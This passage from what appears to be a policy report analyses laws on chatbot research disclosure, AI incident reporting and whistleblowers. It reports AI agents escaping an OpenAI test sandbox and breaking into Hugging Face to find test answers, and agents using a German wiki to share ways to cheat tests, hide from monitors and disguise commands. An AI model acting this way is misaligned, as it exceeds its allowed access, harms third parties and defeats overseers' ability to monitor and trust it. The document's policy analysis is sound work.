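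The bill's yearly audit probably wouldn't fill that gap. Auditors would test the chatbot through controlled accounts and could use only anonymous, aggregated evidence about real users, which protects children's privacy. The test accounts would expose a chatbot that gives dieting tips to a fictional 14-year-old, but they couldn't show effects on real children, such as lost sleep. To detect harm that builds up over weeks, an auditor would need the company's own data on teenagers, including data from any experiments.

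California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will help show how common conversations about suicide are, but not whether chatbots make them more common.

### A public register of studies

Drug regulation has a rule that would reveal the halted study itself. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers. The state said the company had run at least five such trials and published only one, although the unpublished results raised doubts about whether the drug worked and suggested a higher risk of suicidal thinking. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing, settled, and agreed to put summaries of its trials online.

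Medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered at the start, and in 2007 Congress required registration for most trials of regulated drugs. A sponsor must enter a trial in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must generally post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, though it can delay this for some unapproved products. If it stops a trial early, it must give the reason in the entry.

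If the rule applied to chatbots, a company that enrolled its first teenager in an experiment on 1 March would have to register the experiment by 22 March, giving the number of participants, the length of the trial and what it would measure. If managers stopped the experiment on 12 April, they would have to mark it as terminated, explain why, and publish the results by the following April. Under this rule, anyone could have seen in 2020 that Meta had begun Project Mercury, an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook for a week.

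Registration may also lead researchers to report results more honestly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when registration was rare, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Treatments may have become harder to improve on, but the drop is also what one would expect if registration stopped researchers from searching their data for a favorable outcome and presenting it as the one they had planned to measure.

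Many sponsors miss the deadlines, however. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of them, and at any point for 64%. A register still helps, because it shows which results are missing and which sponsor is responsible for reporting them.

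The harder problem for AI is deciding what counts as a study. Drug trials are large and formal, but a technology company may run thousands of product tests a year, most of them on details like the colour of a button, so a register of every test would be useless. Lawmakers could limit it to experiments that measure the health, sleep, mood or safety of users under 18, perhaps above a minimum number of participants. The halted study would clearly qualify. But a test that measured only "satisfaction" would fall outside the rule, even if the company ran it because teenagers were unhappy.

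### Access for outside researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers get data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work and can keep the data secure. The regulator then orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. Researchers must publish their results free of charge.

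The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to minors and to people's mental well-being. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, list the results of tests on new features as an example of data that researchers may request. An approved researcher could in principle request the halted study's data, but she would have to know or guess that it existed, so this kind of access would work much better alongside a register.

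It is also uncertain which chatbots Article 40 covers. Lawmakers wrote the Act with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, and a chatbot has to fit one of the Act's legal categories before its size matters. A feature that searches the web fits more easily than a private conversation with a fictional companion.

The SAFE KIDS Act contains a weaker version. The Federal Trade Commission could let qualified researchers see anonymised, aggregated data from the audits if they had ethics approval and promised to publish and not to re-identify any chatbot provider. A researcher who found that one company's chatbot was far worse for teenagers than the rest could therefore describe the pattern but not tell parents which product to avoid.

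### Power to demand studies

A regulator can also require the company to do the research. Since 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a drug company to run a new study if evidence of a serious risk emerges after its drug goes on sale. Pesticide makers must provide toxicity studies before they may sell a product. Bommasani and colleagues cite pesticide regulation as a case where strict rules and a profitable industry coexist, noting that Californian farms earned $59.4 billion in 2023.

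A regulator with such a power who heard about the halted study could order the company to finish or repeat it with an agreed design. The ethical concerns would be manageable because the experiment only limits some teenagers' use. The Federal Trade Commission's existing orders to chatbot companies cover only the testing that companies already do.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health. The duty applies whether or not the company finished the study or meant to publish it. A similar rule for chatbots would probably cover the halted study, since a randomised experiment on thousands of teenagers that finds more thoughts of self-harm is substantial evidence by most standards.

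The chemicals rule has not always stopped companies from withholding information. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the US Environmental Protection Agency's claims that it had failed to report what it knew about a chemical used to make Teflon. The agency said DuPont had evidence as early as 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus.

### Trade secrets and security

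Companies object that publishing their research would reveal how their products work. A report on a dangerous model might describe its training or safeguards, and even a study of teenagers could show rivals how many young users a company has and which features keep them talking.

US law gives some support to the objection that mandatory publication takes companies' trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's safety data could be its property, and that the government might owe compensation if it published data it had promised to keep secret. But a company that submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure had no such claim. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court went further in companies' favour. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then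 publish. The court struck down the law as an uncompensated taking of trade secrets.

Unlike an ingredient list, though, a finding about sleep doesn't come close to revealing a recipe. Chemicals law makes roughly this distinction. Companies generally can't claim confidentiality for health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, but they can protect details of how they make or mix those chemicals. Under a similar rule, the chatbot company would have to publish what happened to the teenagers with and without a time limit, but could withhold the code that determined when to send them notifications.

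The SAFE KIDS Act would let a company remove from its audit summary any information covered by a third party's confidentiality obligations. Companies sometimes do internal research with outside partners, as Meta did when it ran Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. If a contract with such a partner were enough to justify a redaction, a company could set one up in advance to keep its most sensitive research out of the summary.

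Security is a stronger objection to publishing tests of dangerous abilities, because a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same. The EU's solution, a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public, makes sense for that kind of research. It is much harder to justify for the halted study, because the finding that teenagers slept worse poses no security risk, and the company can protect participants by publishing totals instead of individual records.

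### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it, and it protects companies as well as people. A law that compels speech usually has to survive strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, in which the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts are more lenient about some commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to disclose that clients who lost might owe court costs. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, as long as the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

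Since then courts have narrowed the exception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a Californian law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice did not concern the centres' own services, and its subject was controversial. But the majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

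Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court for the western states bear more directly on safety research. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California rule that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the rule forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. It found that duty probably unconstitutional as well, because it made companies give opinions on which speech harms children and pressed them to censor it. The court reached this conclusion even though the state pointed out that the assessments were confidential.

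*NetChoice* is a serious threat to child-protection plans. The SAFE KIDS Act, for example, would make providers assess risks to children and would ban several kinds of content, such as replies that encourage eating disorders. A company could argue that this is the scheme from *NetChoice* applied to chatbots. The act's defenders might reply that a chatbot's output is a product and not anyone's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against its maker, Character Technologies. Higher courts have not settled the question.

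The *NetChoice* judges also suggested that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might raise no constitutional problem, and that the trouble lay in asking about children's exposure to disfavoured speech. The halted study would meet that distinction because it measured sleep and thoughts of self-harm, and nobody had to judge whether any message was harmful. A register entry giving the number of participants, the length of the trial and the result states facts about the company's own product, so it may be easier to defend in court than a general essay on risk. Companies would probably find it more intrusive, however.

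Their best remaining argument is that the effect of chatbots on teenagers is controversial, so even an accurate result falls outside *Zauderer*. The same appeals court has ruled both ways on disputed science. In 2019 it let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves. The industry denied that phones were dangerous, but the guidelines described in the notice did exist. In 2023 the court rejected California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because the warning implied a conclusion that many scientists disputed and relied on an agency's finding that most regulators disagreed with.

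A law requiring a company to declare "our chatbot harms teenagers" would resemble the glyphosate warning, while a law requiring it to report what its experiment measured would be closer to the Berkeley notice, especially if the company could add its own view of the study's flaws.

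## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Under SB 53, a developer publishes a safety report when it releases a model, and releases may be months apart. Incident-reporting rules are meant to inform an authority of a dangerous event within days. California and the EU already have such rules for the most capable AI models, and similar rules in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. But when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California's emergency office concluded that the state's rule did not apply.

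### The parts of a reporting rule

Lawmakers first have to choose a trigger, the event that a company must report. They can define it by harm, such as a death, or by a model's conduct, such as leaving a test environment. A trigger based on harm is less open to dispute, but the company reports only after someone has been harmed. Authorities can get an earlier warning if the trigger is based on conduct, though the company must judge what its model was doing, which may be unclear even to its own researchers.

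The reporting deadline usually runs from when the company learns of the event. California gives companies 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so a company that is still investigating might say it hasn't discovered one yet. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would make that argument harder to use by starting a 72-hour deadline when a developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

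Who receives incident reports can affect how frank they are. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and compares systems run by regulators with systems run by other agencies. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses and their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. California sends AI incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Cal OES has a confidential channel for these reports, described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also report incidents.

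A report to California needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions about the July break-in that such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. The EU code of practice, by contrast, calls for the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures.

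SB 53 keeps most reports confidential by exempting them from California's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, although the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly summary that doesn't identify companies.

Follow-up reports matter because a fix can fail without anyone noticing. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, used a mathematical model to show that punishing an AI system whenever a monitor catches it cheating can train it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The number of detected incidents could then fall while the cheating continued. He recommends that developers report incidents, the fixes they apply and the results of independent checks to an independent body. The EU code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident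 is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California allows companies to amend their reports but doesn't require them to.

### Triggers and deadlines compared

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) less than a month before the July break-in became public. Two Democrats joined as cosponsors in August, and PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists no votes on the bill. The table compares Moran's bill and Obernolte's with the rules already adopted. "Weights" are the numerical values that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them can run a copy.

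| Rule | What triggers a report | Company's deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from unauthorized access to weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
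| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach | National authorities |
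| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | European AI Office |
| Moran's bill | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent or ongoing danger | Commerce Department |
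| FRONTIER Act, a bill | As in California, but unauthorized access to weights and loss of control count without any injury | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce Department; for imminent danger, the police |

Illinois uses New York's deadlines and the same definition of an incident.

Article 73 has little practical effect yet. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The postponement doesn't affect the code of practice, which details a separate duty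 on developers of general-purpose models.

Moran's bill also sets a 48-hour deadline, but for the Commerce Department. After receiving a report of imminent or ongoing danger, the department would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees. According to a press release published by Capitol Releases, the same deadline would apply to evidence that a model can improve itself. Under the bill's text, it would apply only if that evidence also showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill also has a 30-day deadline, but read literally, it applies only to the supplementary reports that companies send later.

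### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the usual safety filters and put the models in an environment with no direct internet access. Agents built on the models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack.

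The dates below come from Arnold and Llerena and from CTech, an Israeli technology news site that draws on Reuters' reporting.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | Agents leave OpenAI's test environment |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| About 20 July | The two companies first discuss the attack |
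| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by itself. Hochberg writes that OpenAI recognised the attackers as its own models only after Hugging Face's announcement. At the end of July the two companies published more details, and OpenAI promised a fuller account after an internal review (Fortune, 2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but it doesn't specify when the contact began or which authorities were involved.

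If all the rules had applied and their reporting periods had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the EU code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches, 27 July under Moran's bill and 4 August under California's rule. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of those deadlines. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity had started the reporting periods, every deadline would have passed before the agents reached Hugging Face.

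It is unclear whether this case had to be reported under California's SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur here. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena divide this category into three conditions and find it uncertain whether the case meets each one.

The first condition is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Hochberg reports that investigators later found agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. Still, the case for deception is stronger than it was in July.

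The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena read this exclusion as not covering OpenAI's test, and theirs is the better reading. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and there is no sign that it wanted to see whether the agents would attack a real company. KQED disagrees, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

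The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, which is one of the kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But the damage was far below $1 billion, and almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability increases the risk of something worse. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told state legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the investigators' report came out, but its findings on deception probably wouldn't have changed the answer on catastrophic risk.

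State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The incident fits one of the bill's triggers, a model acting autonomously without a user's request, but it would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so the bill might have led to much the same argument.

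The EU code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But OpenAI might still have been exempt, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and the main model in the attack was an internal research model. The two federal bills would probably have required a report. Moran's bill covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems, but only for models the Commerce Department has designated. Obernolte's covers loss of control even without injury, though it doesn't define the term.

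None of the six rules expressly requires a developer to warn a company that its model has attacked. Hugging Face did not hear from OpenAI until about a week after the intrusion ended. A faster report to California or EU officials would have helped Hugging Face only if one of them had passed on the warning.

The investigation that followed depended on OpenAI's permission. The company invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, and set the terms. Their review covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or how well it had responded. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who said such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. California's attorney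 general has opened a separate investigation that doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

### The death of one teenager

Suppose a 16-year-old in Los Angeles dies by suicide after months of long conversations with a chatbot. His parents find the transcripts and write to the company on 1 March.

SB 53 appears not to require a report of the boy's death. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model didn't deceive its developer or escape anyone's control in the ordinary sense. A single death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and this one involved none of the specified kinds of incident. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Even if the company's software had detected the boy's plans while he was alive, SB 53 would not have required the company to alert anyone.

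New York's rule gives the same result because it uses the same definition. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department add triggers, but they must concern serious harm to national security or public safety, and the department might not count one death as such harm. Article 73 makes a death reportable only if it involves a high-risk system, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one.

If the family lived in Lyon instead, the EU code could require the company to report the death by 11 March. The company would have to report if it knew that its model had led to the death or thought a causal link reasonably likely. It could dispute the link, since a boy in distress may turn to a chatbot because he is already ill. The duty therefore depends on the company's own judgment about causation, and the company has the most reason to deny a link.

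Drug regulation avoids that problem. An American drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was the cause. The agency then looks for patterns across many reports. A similar rule for chatbots would cover any credible account of a death that followed conversations about suicide. The regulator couldn't compare services by the number of reports alone, because a service with ten times as many teenage users as another could have more reports even if it were safer. But it could notice that deaths kept following the same kind of conversation, which a family that knows only its own case could not.

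European financial rules require banks to combine repeated IT failures that share an apparent root cause, and to report them as one major incident if together they are serious enough. If AI laws did the same, a series of suicides connected to one fault in a chatbot could count together, whereas SB 53 covers only a "single incident".

Neither approach would cover the halted study, because incident rules apply only to events that happened to a particular person, and the study's harm is visible only as a difference between two groups. The researchers couldn't say which teenagers would have been fine with a time limit.

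### SB 243's yearly count

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many referrals to crisis services they made in the previous calendar year, and to describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish the data on its website, so this information will be more public than anything companies report under SB 53.

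The law requires a count of referrals, which is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before his death. If each of those messages counted as a referral, they would add more than 100 to the total and look like evidence that a safeguard was working. The total would also exclude any case in which a chatbot never detected the user's distress.

Changes over time will be hard to interpret too. If an operator's count doubled, its users might be in more distress, it might have twice as many users, or its software might have become better at recognising danger. Dividing the count by the number of users would help account for growth, but the law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have or how many are minors.

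The procedures may prove more useful than the totals. Parents and researchers could test whether the chatbots do what companies say they do when a user mentions suicide. However, reporting is slow, since a referral made to a teenager in March 2027 would appear in the report due in July 2028.

### The wiki incident and voluntary disclosure

In early September 2026 Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which the company's agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming, as a message board for roughly two months that year. According to the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests and hide their behaviour from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup.

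OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that staff had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial, as Nolan reports it, doesn't address the allegation about executives. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or systems connected with OpenAI visited the wiki. They took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. The evidence is circumstantial, but OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the activity.

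The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories for security breaches or serious harm. Anyone may edit the wiki, so it isn't clear that the agents broke in. OpenAI may have reported the incident out of caution. By contrast, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, got no answer when they asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack.

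Moran's bill would have filled only part of that gap. It would probably have required a report to the Commerce Department, because the agents were trying to evade oversight. But Ryan and Casar aren't among the leaders and committee chairs whom the department would have had to inform, and the public would have had no right to see the report.

OpenAI responded by proposing a voluntary system. It wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out what the company will disclose, how it will decide and what each report will contain. Alongside the framework, it published six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a process for staff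 to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Unlike California's mandatory reports, the voluntary ones are public and can describe behaviour that hurt nobody. After the July attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 covered none of these cases, so outsiders might never have learned of them without voluntary disclosure.

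OpenAI chooses which incidents to include, so readers cannot tell whether its six reports in six months cover nearly all the serious cases or only a few it was comfortable disclosing. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that a more durable solution would be to expand existing laws so that the next incident becomes public whichever company it comes from. Arnold and Llerena add that voluntary systems penalise candour, because a company that reveals its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent.

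OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the July attack the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A stronger law would also require its competitors to report, so the request serves OpenAI's interest as well as the public's.

### Vague triggers, over-reporting and near misses

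The July attack exposed a circular problem in SB 53. A company must decide whether a model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether it has to report, but those are often the questions an investigation should answer. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report events that are likely to change what the government knows about risk, such as unexpected conduct, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. They would also let an agency adjust the list as it learns more.

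Companies can fairly object that "unexpected" is vague too, and that they could be fined for guessing wrong. One answer is to name a few events that always require a report, as the International Health Regulations do. A country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox or any of a few other diseases, without first assessing how dangerous the outbreak is. For other outbreaks it uses judgement. An AI law could list, for example, the theft of a model's weights and a model's unauthorized entry into another company's systems. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. The wiki incident would still require judgement, because few legislators would have thought to list agents passing notes on a public website.

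Broader triggers bring more reports, and too many can make the important ones hard to find. American banks, casinos and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because a business can face a penalty for missing one but rarely for sending too many. AI developers could also have to file many reports, because METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and Moran's bill covers attempts to deceive evaluators. If developers had to file a separate report on each attempt within seven days, the Commerce Department would mostly receive reports that models cheat, which METR's papers already show.

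The bill's exception for behaviour that a test was designed to elicit would remove some of these reports, but not reports of cheating on a test of something else. Arnold and Llerena suggest combining less urgent events in periodic reports, which companies could make anonymous. For urgent events, they would accept a brief notice at first, with details once the company has dealt with the danger. That seems workable, because only a few companies train frontier models. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

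So far, underreporting is a greater concern than overreporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". But a lack of incident reports wouldn't prove a breach, because the reporting threshold is so high that a careful company could go years without reaching it.

Near misses are the most useful reports to collect early, because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Moran's bill includes them only if serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented by something other than the developer's own safeguards, such as another party's actions, a user's lack of skill or luck. This could cover an attack that would have done serious damage if the target had not stopped it, as Hugging Face did. The clause would not cover a case in which the developer's last safeguard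 worked after four others failed, though engineers would learn a lot from it. Including every success of a safeguard would again produce too many reports, so a sensible rule might be to include any case in which only one safeguard remained.

Companies will be reluctant to describe near misses if the reports can be used against them. Moran proposes barring courts from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and barring federal, state and local governments from using the information in it to regulate or punish the company. Officials could still use the information to deal with a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. Plaintiffs could rely on the same facts if they obtained them independently.

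The aviation system also offers protection in exchange for reports, but its waiver covers individual pilots' unintentional violations. Moran's protection would extend to large companies, and to reckless conduct as well as honest mistakes. If a report showed that a developer had ignored repeated warnings, the regulator could not use that information to impose tighter rules on the developer unless it found the same facts from another source.

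## What whistleblower statutes protect and what they leave out

When a law requires a company to publish research or report an incident, the company first decides whether the law applies. In the halted-study example, it would probably decide that no law does, and the public would then depend on someone who had worked on the experiment to disclose it. That person's legal protection depends on five things: who she is, what she reports, how sure she has to be, whom she tells, and what she can recover if the company retaliates.

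The table compares two California laws, the main federal bill and the EU's rules. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the state's general whistleblower law. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | EU directive, through Article 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
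| Who | Employees in any industry | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants, former staff |
| Subject | Breach of any federal, state or local law | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of SB 53 | Breach of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let advanced AI be stolen | Breach of the AI Act, or of EU law in other listed fields |
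| Certainty | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Recipients | Government agencies; a manager; a colleague with power to act | State attorney general; federal authorities; a manager; another safety employee with power to act | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; a manager; a colleague with power to act | The company; national or EU authorities; the public, on conditions |
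| Remedies | Damages, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

The four statutes differ least on how certain a whistleblower must be. Suppose the researcher reports that heavy chatbot use harms teenagers' sleep, and a later analysis finds that the effect was due to chance. She is still protected if a competent researcher could have interpreted the data the same way.

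### California's general law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the legal think tank LawAI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for their staff. It covers employees in any role. It also protects a report to someone who already knows about the problem. The California Supreme Court established this in 2023, in a case about a bar owner who fired an employee for complaining to him about her unpaid wages. The ruling matters for the halted study because the managers who stopped the experiment had seen its result.

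The main limit of section 1102.5 is that the employee must reasonably believe somebody has broken a law. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model can, with a little coaxing, give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway without breaking any law, the section does not protect an employee who warns the government. It also does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

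### SB 53's protection for safety staff

SB 53 closes part of this gap. It protects a "covered employee", which the text reproduced by AGORA defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an employee may report a danger that results from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. The protection applies at every frontier developer, including those whose revenue is too low for the act's heavier duties, and also covers dangers from their smaller models.

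Lawmakers rewrote these provisions before the bill passed. The Assembly made major amendments on 5 September 2025, 24 days before the bill became law, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An earlier draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope LawAI called "close to ideal" because the outsiders who test and audit models are well placed to notice new dangers.

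Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The draft required a risk to more than 100 people, which the act lowered to more than 50. The draft protected reports that a company had misled people about how it managed the most serious risks, while the act protects reports of any breach of the act's rules. The act also forbids contracts that prevent protected reports, while the draft mentioned only rules, regulations and policies.

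SB 53 expressly leaves section 1102.5 in place for employees outside the covered group, so "illusion" is too strong a word for their remaining protection. A marketing employee who learns that her company has published a false safety report is still protected if she reports it to the authorities. She loses protection only if she warns of a danger that breaks no law. Neither provision covers contractors.

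The list of recipients includes the state attorney general and federal authorities, but it also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. Inside the company, a covered employee may report to anyone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem, so a company lawyer who does no safety work might not qualify.

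Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee whose fear is honest but unreasonable could therefore use the channel correctly and have no protection under SB 53 if the company works out who she is.

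SB 53 forbids contracts that block reports to the recipients it lists, which do not include the public. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by two whistleblower lawyers, overstates the act by crediting it with banning confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

### The federal proposals

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, applies to any business that pays people for work, whatever its revenue or the size of its models. It covers independent contractors as well as employees, but it probably doesn't cover unpaid outside testers, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays.

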